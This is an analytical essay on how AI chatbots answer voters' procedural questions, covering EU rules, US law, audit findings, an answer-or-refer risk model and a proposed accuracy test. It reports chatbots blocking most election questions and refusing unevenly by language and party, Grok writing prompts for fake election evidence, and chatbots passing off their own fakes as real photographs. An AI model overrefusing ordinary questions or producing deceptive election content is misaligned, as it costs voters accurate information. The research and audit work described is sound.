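The European Union regulates how large companies manage the risk of false answers instead of punishing individual answers. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections. These duties apply once the European Commission formally designates a service, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

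In 2024 the Commission published guidelines on how to meet these duties during elections. It asked companies to base AI-generated election information on reliable sources where possible, such as the electoral authorities, and to make sure the answers represent those sources correctly. It also asked them to warn users about errors, point them to official information, test their systems before elections, and measure how accurately they answer electoral questions. The request to measure accuracy goes further than anything in the New Jersey bill.

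The guidelines aren't themselves binding. A designated company may choose other measures if it can show the Commission that they reduce the risk. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already on the Commission's list in 2024, so the guidelines covered the AI answers built into them. ChatGPT was not on the list. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for designation.

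In May 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over information about the risks of generative AI in Bing, including false answers that could mislead voters. Its prominent cases since then have concerned other problems. In December 2024 it began investigating whether TikTok had failed to limit manipulation around Romania's presidential election, and in January 2026 it began investigating sexualised images made with Grok. In February 2025 it gave national regulators a toolkit for applying the Act during elections.

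An American state could require companies to publish their chatbots' error rates on voting questions, but that would still be compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court objected that the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A count of the wrong registration deadlines a chatbot gives would be easier to defend, because it is a fact about the company's own product and doesn't require an opinion.

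## Do facts about voting procedure deserve a stricter standard than other answers?

AI companies can hold their chatbots to a standard that legislatures could not easily impose. A state needs a compelling interest before it punishes what people say about voting, but OpenAI or Google can decide that a wrong registration deadline is a serious fault and assign engineers to work on it. They could treat voting procedure as a separate category, as the courts did, or treat a wrong deadline like any other wrong answer.

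Companies say they aim for the truth in every answer, so a strict standard has to require more than that. Suppose it requires the chatbot to take voting rules from an official source and include every step and exception the voter needs, and requires the company to test this before each election and quickly fix what fails. Answers need to be complete because, as States United found, a chatbot can describe registration correctly without mentioning the website where the voter could register. Meeting this standard takes money and staff that a company could use for other subjects.

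### Do the courts' reasons carry over?

The requirement that a statement be checkable carries over from courts to AI companies almost unchanged. In court it keeps prosecutors from punishing opinions, and for a company it makes testing possible. De la Fuente and colleagues could write an answer key for 150 combinations of question and state, but nobody could write one for questions about who deserves to win. Drug doses, tax deadlines and senators' voting records are just as easy to check, however, so checkability makes a strict standard for voting rules workable without showing that they need one more than tax rules do.

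A chatbot's error can also make someone lose their vote, since a wrong date does the same harm whether or not anyone lied. Liars choose whom to mislead, usually the other party's supporters, while a chatbot's errors reach whoever asks. But Spanish answers were worse in the ISD audit, so chatbots could still cause Spanish speakers to lose more votes than English speakers, without anyone intending it.

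The argument that counterspeech comes too late changes more when applied to chatbots. Douglass Mackey's tweets were public, so the Clinton campaign could see such images circulating and arrange a reply. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen, and no opponent or election clerk knows about it. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore advise election officials to put voters' likely questions to chatbots regularly, log the errors and report them. The company that runs the chatbot can do more than any clerk, since it can correct the answer for everyone who asks later. It can also put an official link under every answer, so that a voter who gets a wrong answer can check it at once.

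Judges also worried that a ban would silence people with something worth saying. A strict standard for chatbots could have a similar effect, because their makers might respond by blocking questions. Whether they do depends largely on how the standard counts a missing answer. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) covered the Washington Post's test under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate", although 48% was the share of voter guides that named no congressional district. Companies have a reason to let their chatbots guess if critics count missing answers as errors, and a reason to block questions if critics count only false statements.

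The fear of state censorship mostly doesn't apply when an AI company sets its own accuracy standard. The company can't jail anyone, the First Amendment doesn't bind it, and a dissatisfied user can open a different chatbot. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether users have a right to receive information from chatbots, and one option it discusses is that this right obliges governments not to regulate information providers too strongly. On that reading, a company would still be free to set its own standard.

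In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) argue that AI companies have a new kind of power because they supply the words themselves, whereas social media companies sort what people say. When a handful of companies write answers for half the adult population, their internal rules affect public debate even without the force of law.

A government's influence can also reach users through a company's model. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* describes a study by the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The study found that major AI systems were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive governments. A government has little to gain from influencing answers about polling hours, but a great deal to gain from influencing those about whether an election was stolen.

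### A standard without intent

The knowledge requirement in laws against voting lies protects speakers who honestly believe what they say. An accuracy standard has no such requirement. If a company applied one to its chatbot, the requirement would excuse nearly every error that auditors have found, because nobody at the company knew about the particular answer.

Leaving the requirement out is fair because the consequences for whoever made the mistake are so different. A volunteer who repeats last year's deadline shouldn't face prison, but a company that finds the same mistake in its chatbot only has to fix it. The standard is closer to the one people apply to a railway timetable, where a wrong departure time can make passengers miss their train even if the printer meant well.

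The Brennan Center's *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* proposes that laws against deceiving voters cover developers who design and distribute a tool in order to suppress votes, even if nobody can prove that they knew a specific claim was false. This would still leave out honest mistakes, since the developer must intend to keep people from voting. But the Brennan Center also wants developers to have a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to voters, which could cover honest mistakes. After several published audits, a company can hardly argue that it could not foresee its chatbot giving some voters an old deadline.

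### The case for strictness about procedure alone

The best argument for a strict standard limited to voting procedure is that each question has one right answer for a given voter, whatever their party. A Republican and a Democrat in Phoenix have the same number of days to fix a signature problem. A company can therefore insist that its assistant give the right number without taking a political side, but insisting on a particular answer about whether mail voting is a good idea would mean taking one.

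Election officials come close to supporting a stricter standard when they tell voters whom to trust. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told ABC News that "the most trusted source are people who administer elections". He was advising voters, not setting a rule for AI companies, but his advice assumes that somebody has the authority to say what the voting rules are. States United explains that the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first, and no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for accuracy. Nobody has comparable authority over a question such as whether a candidate would ruin the economy.

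OpenAI and Anthropic already treat voting procedure as separate from other political questions, but neither has published accuracy targets that would commit it to a strict standard. OpenAI says that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results", and it has a separate policy of political neutrality for everything else people ask about politics. Anthropic describes when, where and how to vote as "simpler questions" and tests political answers for balance.

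Voting procedure is also a small enough subject to test thoroughly, whereas no company could write a complete answer key for politics. At ISD's rate of 15 questions per state, covering all 50 states would take 750 questions in each language, slightly more than the 600-odd prompts in Anthropic's test of whether Claude searches the web. Polling places and districts would also need a lookup tool, but a test of this size could cover the state rules that chatbots got wrong most often.

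A voter mainly needs to know which rule officials will apply this week, even when parties are fighting over that rule in court, as they have over Pennsylvania's undated ballots. A chatbot can state the rule and add that a court may change it, without judging which side should win the case.

### The case for one standard

A company could reasonably object that a voting deadline is no more important than many other deadlines. A tenant who believes the wrong date for contesting an eviction may lose a home, and a patient who takes the wrong dose of a drug may die. One lost vote very rarely changes who wins an election. If a company ranked errors by how much they hurt the person asking, many medical and legal errors would rank above a wrong polling place.

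Giving one topic a special category can also draw attention away from other topics. This seems to happen even within elections. De la Fuente and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic often arrange outside help before general elections, which prioritizes major national elections and does too little for primaries, local races and off-year votes. They also warn that chatbots may do worse on less visible civic matters, which get less official guidance and news coverage than elections do. The deadline in an eviction case in a small county might be one such matter.

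Errors about politics may be more common than errors about procedure. Forum AI's 36% error rate for election news, reported by Bloomberg Government, is well above the rates in the midterm audits of voting procedure, though the comparison is rough. Jang and colleagues studied political and election answers from an older model, ChatGPT-4o mini, less than two weeks before the 2024 election. They sorted its faults into inaccuracies, hedging, omissions and "bullshit", none of which is specific to voting. If a company improved only its assistant's answers about polling hours, the assistant could look reliable in November and still have the same faults on other subjects.

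Elections are unusual in that every mistake about them takes effect by the same day, thousands of people in one state may receive the same wrong answer, and nobody can vote again the following week. A court can sometimes excuse a late filing, but a poll worker can't accept a ballot the day after the election. These features justify extra care before an election, but not less care with answers about drug doses.

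The objection is therefore a better reason to widen the category than to abolish it. Tax deadlines, eligibility rules for public benefits and time limits in court resemble voting rules in the ways that matter most. An official body sets them, anyone can check them, and a person who gets them wrong may permanently lose something. A company could hold answers about all of these to the same strict standard, starting with voting, where election officials and groups like Democracy Works have already organised much of the data. Medical advice would need a different test because the right answer often depends on the patient.

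### Should the strict standard cover claims of fraud?

Some false statements may keep people from voting without misstating a rule. Someone who believes the machines switch votes has little reason to stand in line for an hour. The Detroit robocalls were meant to frighten people away from mail voting with stories about police and debt collectors, but they did not misstate any deadlines.

The Brennan Center wants to ban content intended to mislead voters about where, when or how to vote. It also asks legislators to consider banning some content intended to cast false doubt on an election's legitimacy, such as a fake video of someone tampering with ballots. Another of its proposals would ban manipulated images, audio and video in the 60 days before an election if they show broken voting machines, emergencies at polling places or election workers turning voters away, and if the person spreading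 them knows they are fake and wants to stop people from voting.

False claims about elections can cause harm beyond lost votes. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of such claims. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* discusses a theory that citizens have an interest both in being well informed and in their fellow citizens being well informed, because badly informed people may support harmful policies or fall for demagogues. A lie that a count was rigged damages both interests, arguably more than a wrong closing time for the polls does.

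Some fraud claims are also easier to check than they sound. According to Norden, nearly every American vote now leaves a paper record, with Louisiana the main exception, and officials audit the paper to make sure the machines counted correctly. A recount can therefore test the claim that "the machines in this county switched 5,000 votes," but it can't test the claim that "mail voting invites fraud," which mixes facts about risk with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

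The trouble with a wider standard is that real problems discourage voters too. A true report of a three-hour queue at a polling place may keep more people at home than a false story about hacked machines. Fraud also occasionally happens. North Carolina's election board ordered a new congressional election in 2019 after a political operative ran an illegal scheme to collect absentee ballots. A chatbot trained to reject every claim of fraud would have been wrong about that case.

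A rule that covers whatever might discourage voting is therefore too broad. OpenAI's switch to cartoons in October 2026 came close to such a rule, because it also covers pictures that "may discourage voting". The company says this still allows illustration and social commentary, and requiring a cartoon is a mild restriction. But the rule could also affect a campaigner who wants a realistic picture of a long queue to argue for more polling places. A narrower rule would cover only specific factual claims that can be checked against official records, such as the one about 5,000 switched votes. The Brennan Center's bans are also narrower, but because they require intent. They apply to people who make or spread fakes, so they don't determine how accurate a chatbot should be when a worried voter asks about fraud.

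### The case for caution

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, argues against broad restrictions on chatbots. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) tested eight models for the group with 512 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects including elections and misinformation. The models refused less often than in a similar exercise in 2024, but the companies' written policies were still vague. The researchers warn that systems that filter out certain views will create "orthodoxies", unstated limits on what people may debate.

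Vague definitions make this more likely. In the group's 2024 study, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found that no company both clearly defined misinformation and named the harm its rules were meant to prevent. Calvet-Bademunt's later paper, *Position: AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, examines eight companies' policies as of January 2026 and again finds vague bans and poorly explained harms. Its criteria come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

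FIRE, the American free-speech group, would let the law punish people who use AI for fraud or harassment but opposes banning AI from discussing controversial politics. It also warns against blocking speech before anyone has created it. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt similarly says in Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025) that heavy restrictions on chatbots' answers harm "the diversity of perspective I can obtain".

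A second reason for caution is that official sources are sometimes wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues tell election offices to look for stale pages and PDFs from earlier elections that are still online. Officials can also be partisan. Norden told Hendrix that AI companies should plan for federal agencies publishing bad election information, which a chatbot that always defers to officials would repeat.

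These objections are strong against a broad filter but much weaker against an accuracy standard for procedure. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept safeguards that are clearly defined and proportionate. They also think strict controls are often appropriate for a customer service chatbot, because people use it for a specific practical task rather than to explore ideas. Someone who asks ChatGPT when the polls close is doing much the same thing, even though ChatGPT can discuss anything. There is only one correct closing time, so requiring a chatbot to give it doesn't deprive the user of other perspectives.

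The same standard would also do well on the Article 19 criteria. A company can write the rule in one sentence, its aim is to protect the right to vote, and correcting an answer is less restrictive than blocking the question. Anthropic's ban on spreading "misleading information about voting processes" is less precise, since it could cover an argument about how officials count votes as well as a false deadline. Anthropic is working with The Future of Free Speech and two other groups to review how its models handle free expression, and that review would be a good time to narrow the wording.

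A chatbot should still be careful about which officials it trusts. A county clerk has authority over the address of a polling place, but a federal agency that alleges widespread fraud has no comparable authority over whether the fraud occurred. A chatbot could defer to election offices on the rules they administer and weigh everything else they publish against other evidence.

### Why chatbots do better on fraud claims

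Chatbots seem to have more trouble with procedural facts such as deadlines than with conspiracy theories. In the ISD audit, they refuted 91% of misleading claims in English but gave accurate and complete answers to only 71% of voters' questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also reports that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states, and did better than ordinary search results. AI search summaries did worse than search results, though they still pushed back most of the time.

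Different grading standards explain part of the 20-point gap. A refutation passed if it rejected the main claim, but an answer about procedure also had to include every detail the voter needed. If answers that were correct on the main point but incomplete count as successes, the English score for procedure rises from 71% to about 88%, close enough to the 91% for refutations that chance could explain the difference. In Spanish a gap remains, with 89% for refutations and about 82% for procedure.

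A stricter grade would also make the refutations look worse. The chatbots in the Brennan Center's study disputed every conspiracy theory, but one in three responses contained a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations, according to a passage of the study that Hendrix quotes. By that measure, chatbots are roughly as unreliable on the details of fraud claims as on the details of procedure. But a wrong detail about a deadline may keep someone from voting, while a voter who gets a wrong detail about a past election still knows when to vote. This supports a stricter standard for procedure, based more on the consequences of small errors than on how often chatbots make them.

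Chatbots probably refuted the best-known false claims well because journalists had already debunked them. De la Fuente and colleagues found weaker answers about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots), the security of voting machines and noncitizen voting, where the claims are less concrete. If coverage is the cause, chatbots should also do poorly on local court deadlines and benefit rules, which few journalists write about, and this favours one standard for all answers.

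Supporters of a wider standard can point to the same weak spots. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, though given the state's history, a hedged answer isn't necessarily bad. The Brennan Center's test of images is better evidence. According to Norden, the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognising AI-generated pictures and sometimes described fakes they had made as real photographs. A chatbot that rejects a rumour about stuffed ballot boxes might therefore accept a fake photograph of one.

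The results are also somewhat reassuring for people who worry about filters, because chatbots refuted the claims by answering the questions. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked Grok 4 first of eight models for its openness to free expression, and a later version of Grok was the only model in the ISD audit to refute the North Carolina claim. But Grok also wrote the Brennan Center's researchers a hundred prompts for fake election evidence when most other chatbots refused. A chatbot can discuss a subject openly and still be accurate about it, but people can still misuse it.

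### What would change minds

Whether voting should have a separate standard depends partly on whether work on voting comes at the expense of other subjects. To test this, researchers could write 15 questions per state about eviction, unemployment benefits and small-claims courts, and grade the answers as ISD did. They could then repeat both this test and the voting test after companies add new election data. If only the answers about voting improved, critics of a separate standard would have evidence that companies had neglected other subjects, though they would still have to show that the companies could have improved both. If the other answers also improved because the companies had learned to use official data better, a separate standard for voting would look like a sensible first step.

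People who want the stricter standard to cover fraud claims would have to show that the way chatbots answer questions about fraud affects whether people vote. Researchers could test this without telling anyone a falsehood. They could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that firmly refutes claims about rigged machines or to one that hedges, then check public voter files to see who voted. A clear difference in turnout would be a strong reason to treat such answers more like answers about deadlines. If turnout didn't differ, supporters of a narrow standard could fairly say that a wrong date does a kind of damage that a vague answer about fraud doesn't.

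The concern that filters spread would be easier to settle if companies published what they block. The Brennan Center, which is open to a wider ban, also wants the law to make developers disclose which kinds of election questions their chatbots block and where they send users instead. After several elections, these disclosures would show whether the filters still covered only dates, places and eligibility, or had grown to include arguments about voter ID or mail voting, as critics expect.

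A strict standard based on official pages makes sense only if those pages are wrong much less often than chatbots are. Checking this would require auditing election websites with the same answer key that researchers use for chatbots. Pennsylvania's page on mail voting omits a court ruling, which suggests that an audit would find some problems.

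## When should a chatbot answer, refer or refuse?

If a user asks a chatbot for a text message telling the other party's supporters to vote on the wrong day, a refusal protects voters and does little harm to honest people. But refusing to tell a voter what day the election is may keep them from voting.

### Refusing a liar and refusing a voter

A few people have honest reasons to want false text about voting. An election office might need a sample hoax for staff training, or a novelist might need one for a plot, but either could easily write it themselves. More often, the request probably comes from someone who has the election date wrong and wants to send the neighbours a reminder. The chatbot can correct the date and write the reminder, which helps this user but not someone trying to mislead voters. It has to refuse only if the user insists on the wrong date, so it seldom needs to guess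 the user's motives.

A filter that blocks a whole subject can't separate requests for propaganda from ordinary questions. In 2024, the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur reported that Microsoft's Copilot could produce propaganda for the European Parliament election, and Microsoft then promised safeguards. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from May onwards, a separate layer of software appears to have stopped many of Copilot's election answers and shown a stock message instead, such as "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". The researchers tested Copilot in ten languages with 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the EU election and half about the American one. In English, it blocked 93% of the EU questions and 96% of the US ones.

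Google's chatbot was even stricter, answering only 2% of the election prompts that Stanusch and colleagues gave it. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that the main chatbots have since started answering more election questions. For most voters' questions, the choice is therefore now between an answer and a referral.

### Comparing an answer with a link

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "it is important to think about what is the alternative," adding that few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. Voters can lose their vote because a chatbot gave them a wrong answer or because it gave them a link they ignored. A simple rule for choosing between answering and referring is to compare these two risks.

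Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot's answer contains an error that misleads the voter. Let *f* be the share of voters who follow the link when the chatbot gives only a referral, and *m* the chance that a voter left without an answer fails to vote properly. Assume for now that everyone who follows the link finds the right rule. Referral alone then fails with probability (1 − *f*) × *m*, and the chatbot should answer when *p* is smaller than that.

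This example assumes that *f* is 70% and *m* is 10%, neither of which the audits measured. Out of 1,000 voters who receive only a link, 300 would ignore it and 30 of those would fail to vote properly, so the risk of referral is 3%. If *p* is 5.9%, the share of misleading answers in the October Dewey sample, the chatbot should refer, because its answers would mislead 59 voters in 1,000. If *p* fell to 1%, it should answer, because it would mislead only ten.

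A prominent official link below the answer lowers the risk, because some voters will check the answer and catch any error. If *g* is the share who do, the risk falls to *p* × (1 − *g*).

| Response | Voters harmed per 1,000 if *p* = 5.9% | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 59 | 10 |
| Referral alone | 30 | 30 |
| Answer with a link that 70% check | 18 | 3 |
| Answer with a link that 10% check | 53 | 9 |

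Someone who already has an answer has less reason to click a link. At an error rate of 5.9%, about half of all voters would have to check the link for an answer with a link to do better than a bare referral. If people used the link equally often in both cases, *g* would equal *f*, and the answer with a link would do better whenever *p* was below *m*, which is 10% here.

The rule is biased toward caution in two ways. It counts every misleading answer as a lost vote, although some voters will notice the error or never act on it. If only half of misled voters acted on the error, the 5.9% would shrink to 2.95%, just below the risk of referral. The rule also assumes that official pages are always right and easy to use, and Pennsylvania's page on mail ballots shows that they aren't. But *m* may well be lower than 10%, because voters without an answer, unlike misled voters, know they still need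 one and can look elsewhere.

The result also depends on the product. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the Dewey audit, according to Bot Mutiny, so an average across seven products overstates the error rates of some and understates those of others. The type of error matters as well. In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and a voter who trusted them could have missed the chance to register.

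### Do people follow links?

An *f* of 70% looks very high compared with how often people click links in general. Researchers at Pew recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

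These differences remained after the researchers accounted for search wording and each person's habits, but they can't prove from the data that the summaries caused the differences. The researchers also collected the search pages in April, weeks after the panelists visited them, so some people may have seen different pages from the ones on record.

In a smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even for ChatGPT, whose references drew the most attention, students clicked on them only about 12% of the time, yet their satisfaction was mostly above four out of five. Twelve students are too few for a precise rate, and the questions included why leaves change color in the fall, which gave students little reason to check. Still, they rarely opened the sources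 even though their task was to judge accuracy.

Both studies mostly measured what people do with links that come with an answer, which is closer to *g* than to *f*. The 15% of visits without an AI summary is nearer to *f*, though many of those searches will have had nothing to do with an urgent task, and Google often displays facts on the page in other ways. If *m* is 10% and *f* were as low as 15%, referral alone would fail 8.5% of voters, and the chatbot should answer even with an error rate of 5.9%. At that error rate, the two options would fail the same share of voters if 41% followed the link. The case for withholding an answer therefore depends on voters following links much more often than people usually do online.

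Voters may click a link more often if it lets them complete their task. A link to a state's home page leaves them to search again. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that chats should connect people directly to sources such as "the website where you can actually register to vote".

General warnings about AI errors are a weak safeguard. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, by Kıyak and colleagues, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, considers generic advice to "check information"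 an unhelpful safeguard for elections.

Source citations did better in the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, apparently because they make checking easier. Explanations could backfire because they made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Warnings about where a system tends to fail also looked promising. With this kind of warning, an assistant would tell an Arizona voter with a signature problem "This deadline changed recently, so confirm it with your county today" instead of "AI can make mistakes". No study in the review compared topics, so it is unknown whether people are naturally more careful with voting rules than with, say, product advice.

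A citation can also make a wrong deadline look well researched. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that most chatbots cited a source in the large majority of their answers about news, but that citing sources did not mean the answers were accurate. The official link should therefore lead to a page that states the relevant rule.

### Who gets refused

Chatbots have refused to answer some groups of users more often than others. Copilot blocked only 23% of the EU questions in Greek and 20% of the US ones in German, far fewer than in English. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of the test three months later, blocking in English had dropped from 90% to 30%. They found this change by chance, since Microsoft had said little about it.

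They concluded that chatbots should block election questions strictly and in every language unless companies find other effective safeguards. They had reason to, because ChatGPT, which blocked little, had falsely stated that no member state makes voting in EU elections compulsory. The decision rule partly supports them for that period. In January 2024, testers for Proof News rated 40% of chatbots' election answers harmful. If *p* were near that, referral would be the better choice even if nobody followed the link, since *m* is only 10%. This argument is much weaker at 2026 error rates. Copilot's stock message was also a poor referral, because it sent people to Bing's search results instead of an election office.

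Chatbots now rarely refuse outright in many political tasks. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested requests for help writing about political issues before Sweden's election, and the models refused 0.9% of them, with rates from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 1% of political requests, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%.

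Whether a chatbot refuses can still depend heavily on the language and wording of the prompt. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on Swiss referendum questions. Gemini refused 98% of short prompts in German but only 13% of those with full background information, and it refused 54% in Romansh, a Swiss minority language. With longer prompts, Grok refused at least half the time in French but only about a quarter of the time in German. A chatbot may reasonably decline to take sides in a referendum, but whether it does shouldn't depend on the user's language. The closest evidence on voting procedure questions is the Dewey test, in which chatbots failed to answer more than twice as often in Spanish as in English.

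A chatbot that refuses unevenly can also look partisan. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) found that an older Claude model declined to predict exit-poll answers about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. This may have been an accident of wording, but a Harris supporter who noticed it would have had reason to distrust the chatbot's other answers.

Auditors can easily miss refusals. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused 10% of prompts about the EU election when researchers entered them by hand, but none of those they sent through its API. Neither ChatGPT nor Copilot refused any prompts about the US presidential election. Auditors who search for phrases like "I can't help with that" can also mistake answers for refusals. In a test before Hungary's 2026 election, ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes formally declined to advise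 on how to vote and then gave substantive guidance, according to Liberties, a European civil liberties group.

### Five questions

The decision to answer is easiest for "When is the election?" A general election for Congress has one date for the whole country, so a company can check it once and store it. Muse Spark gave the wrong day in two answers, so *p* isn't quite zero, but no plausible error rate here would justify withholding the date. Primary dates vary by state, so for those the chatbot needs to know the user's state.

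A chatbot usually needs more information to answer "Where do I vote?" In one question from the ISD audit, an imaginary voter gave only a county, Harris County in Texas, which has millions of residents. The chatbot should ask for the full address and look it up in official data. If it can't, it should refer the voter to the state's lookup tool. When chatbots named a congressional district in the test by Schaul and Duncan, they were wrong 22% of the time. If guesses about polling places were that unreliable, a link alone would be safer than a guess even if every voter ignored the link, as long as *m* stayed at 10%.

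A chatbot should answer questions about ID rules and include the exceptions. de la Fuente and colleagues asked whether a utility bill or bank statement works as ID in Ohio. Ohio accepted both until a 2023 law, so a chatbot that relies on old web pages can easily get this wrong. "No" would be correct for someone voting in person, but the voter also needs to know which cards count and what to do if they have none with them. Omissions that could lose someone a vote should be counted in *p*. By that measure, some chatbots' answers about the hardest states may be worse than a referral, and the company should send those voters to the official page until the answers improve.

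A rule under litigation is harder to answer questions about because it may change overnight. The chatbot should state the rule that officials apply now, give the date of that information and mention the court case. It can often add advice that is safe however the court rules. In Pennsylvania, for instance, it can tell voters to date the envelope. It can tell anyone who has already mailed an undated one that the ballot can still count and that the county can confirm its status. Every chatbot in the ISD audit got the Pennsylvania rule wrong at least once, so giving only a link may be safer until a chatbot does better on it.

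"Is mail voting safe?" has no single correct answer, so *p* is undefined for the question as a whole. The voter might be worried about lost ballots, tampering or fraud across the country. The chatbot can explain how the state tracks ballots and checks signatures, give the evidence on how often fraud occurs, and let the voter judge whether the risk is acceptable. The strict standard would apply to the explanation of ballot tracking and signature checks, which states procedural facts.

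A link helps here too, but chatbots provide one less often in Spanish. When ISD asked misleading questions, many of them about fraud and voting security, 81% of English responses sent the user to official sources, compared with 69% of Spanish ones.

The same approach suits another question from the ISD audit, whether immigration officers will be at the polls in Arizona. A chatbot can say what the law allows and whom to call about a problem, but it can't promise what officers will do. A confident prediction either way could mislead a frightened voter.

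### A standard that can be tested

A company could commit to a public test based on this rule. It would start with a verified answer sheet for each state, like those that de la Fuente and colleagues compiled for ten states. They consulted current and former election officials to make sure that voters really ask the questions. Officials in each state should approve its sheet, and every entry should show the date it was last checked.

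Graders would then score errors on a simple scale of potential harm, separating trivial gaps from omissions that could get a ballot rejected.

| Grade | Example | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Could cost a vote | A registration deadline later than the real one | Toward the maximum error rate |
| Could waste the voter's time | Advice to request a mail ballot in a state that sends one to every voter | Reported separately |
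| Harmless gap | No mention that voters can track their ballot online | Reported separately |
| No answer | A refusal, an error message or a bare link | Toward its own limit |

The last row needs its own limit because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing everything. Referrals that the decision rule favors, such as pointing to a lookup tool when a voter won't give an address, shouldn't count toward that limit.

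A limit of 1% would be reasonable for errors that could make someone lose their vote. If *m* is 10%, a chatbot that meets this limit does better than a bare link unless more than 90% of voters follow the link, and none of the evidence suggests that so many would. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below 1%, a chatbot could make at most two such errors in a 750-question test covering every state. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% would have about a 6% chance of making three or fewer. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the result would be less certain if the same mistake recurred in several states.

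One run isn't enough to find unstable answers. If a chatbot gives a wrong deadline one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of catching the error, while five runs have a 41% chance. Only the first run should count toward the 1% limit, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent evidence. The company could use the extra runs to find which questions need work.

The same limit should apply to each language separately, so that good English answers can't hide bad Spanish ones. Testers should use the apps that voters use and try several user profiles. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "I am a Democrat" to election questions and found that every model they analysed changed its answers to some degree. It may be harmless for a chatbot to tailor its answer when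 someone asks why an election matters, but the registration deadline it gives should never depend on the user's party.

Companies would also have to repeat the test. Cen and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. The answers sometimes drifted gradually and sometimes shifted suddenly, and some of these changes matched no announced update. Passing the test in June is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass in October. A company should rerun a state's questions within days of any court ruling or new law that changes the answer sheet. It should rerun the whole test after each model update and every week in the last month before an election.

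If a chatbot fails on one question in one state, its maker could replace that answer with an official link until a new test shows the problem is fixed. An outdated answer about signatures in Arizona, for example, is no reason for the chatbot to stop telling voters in Ohio when the polls close.
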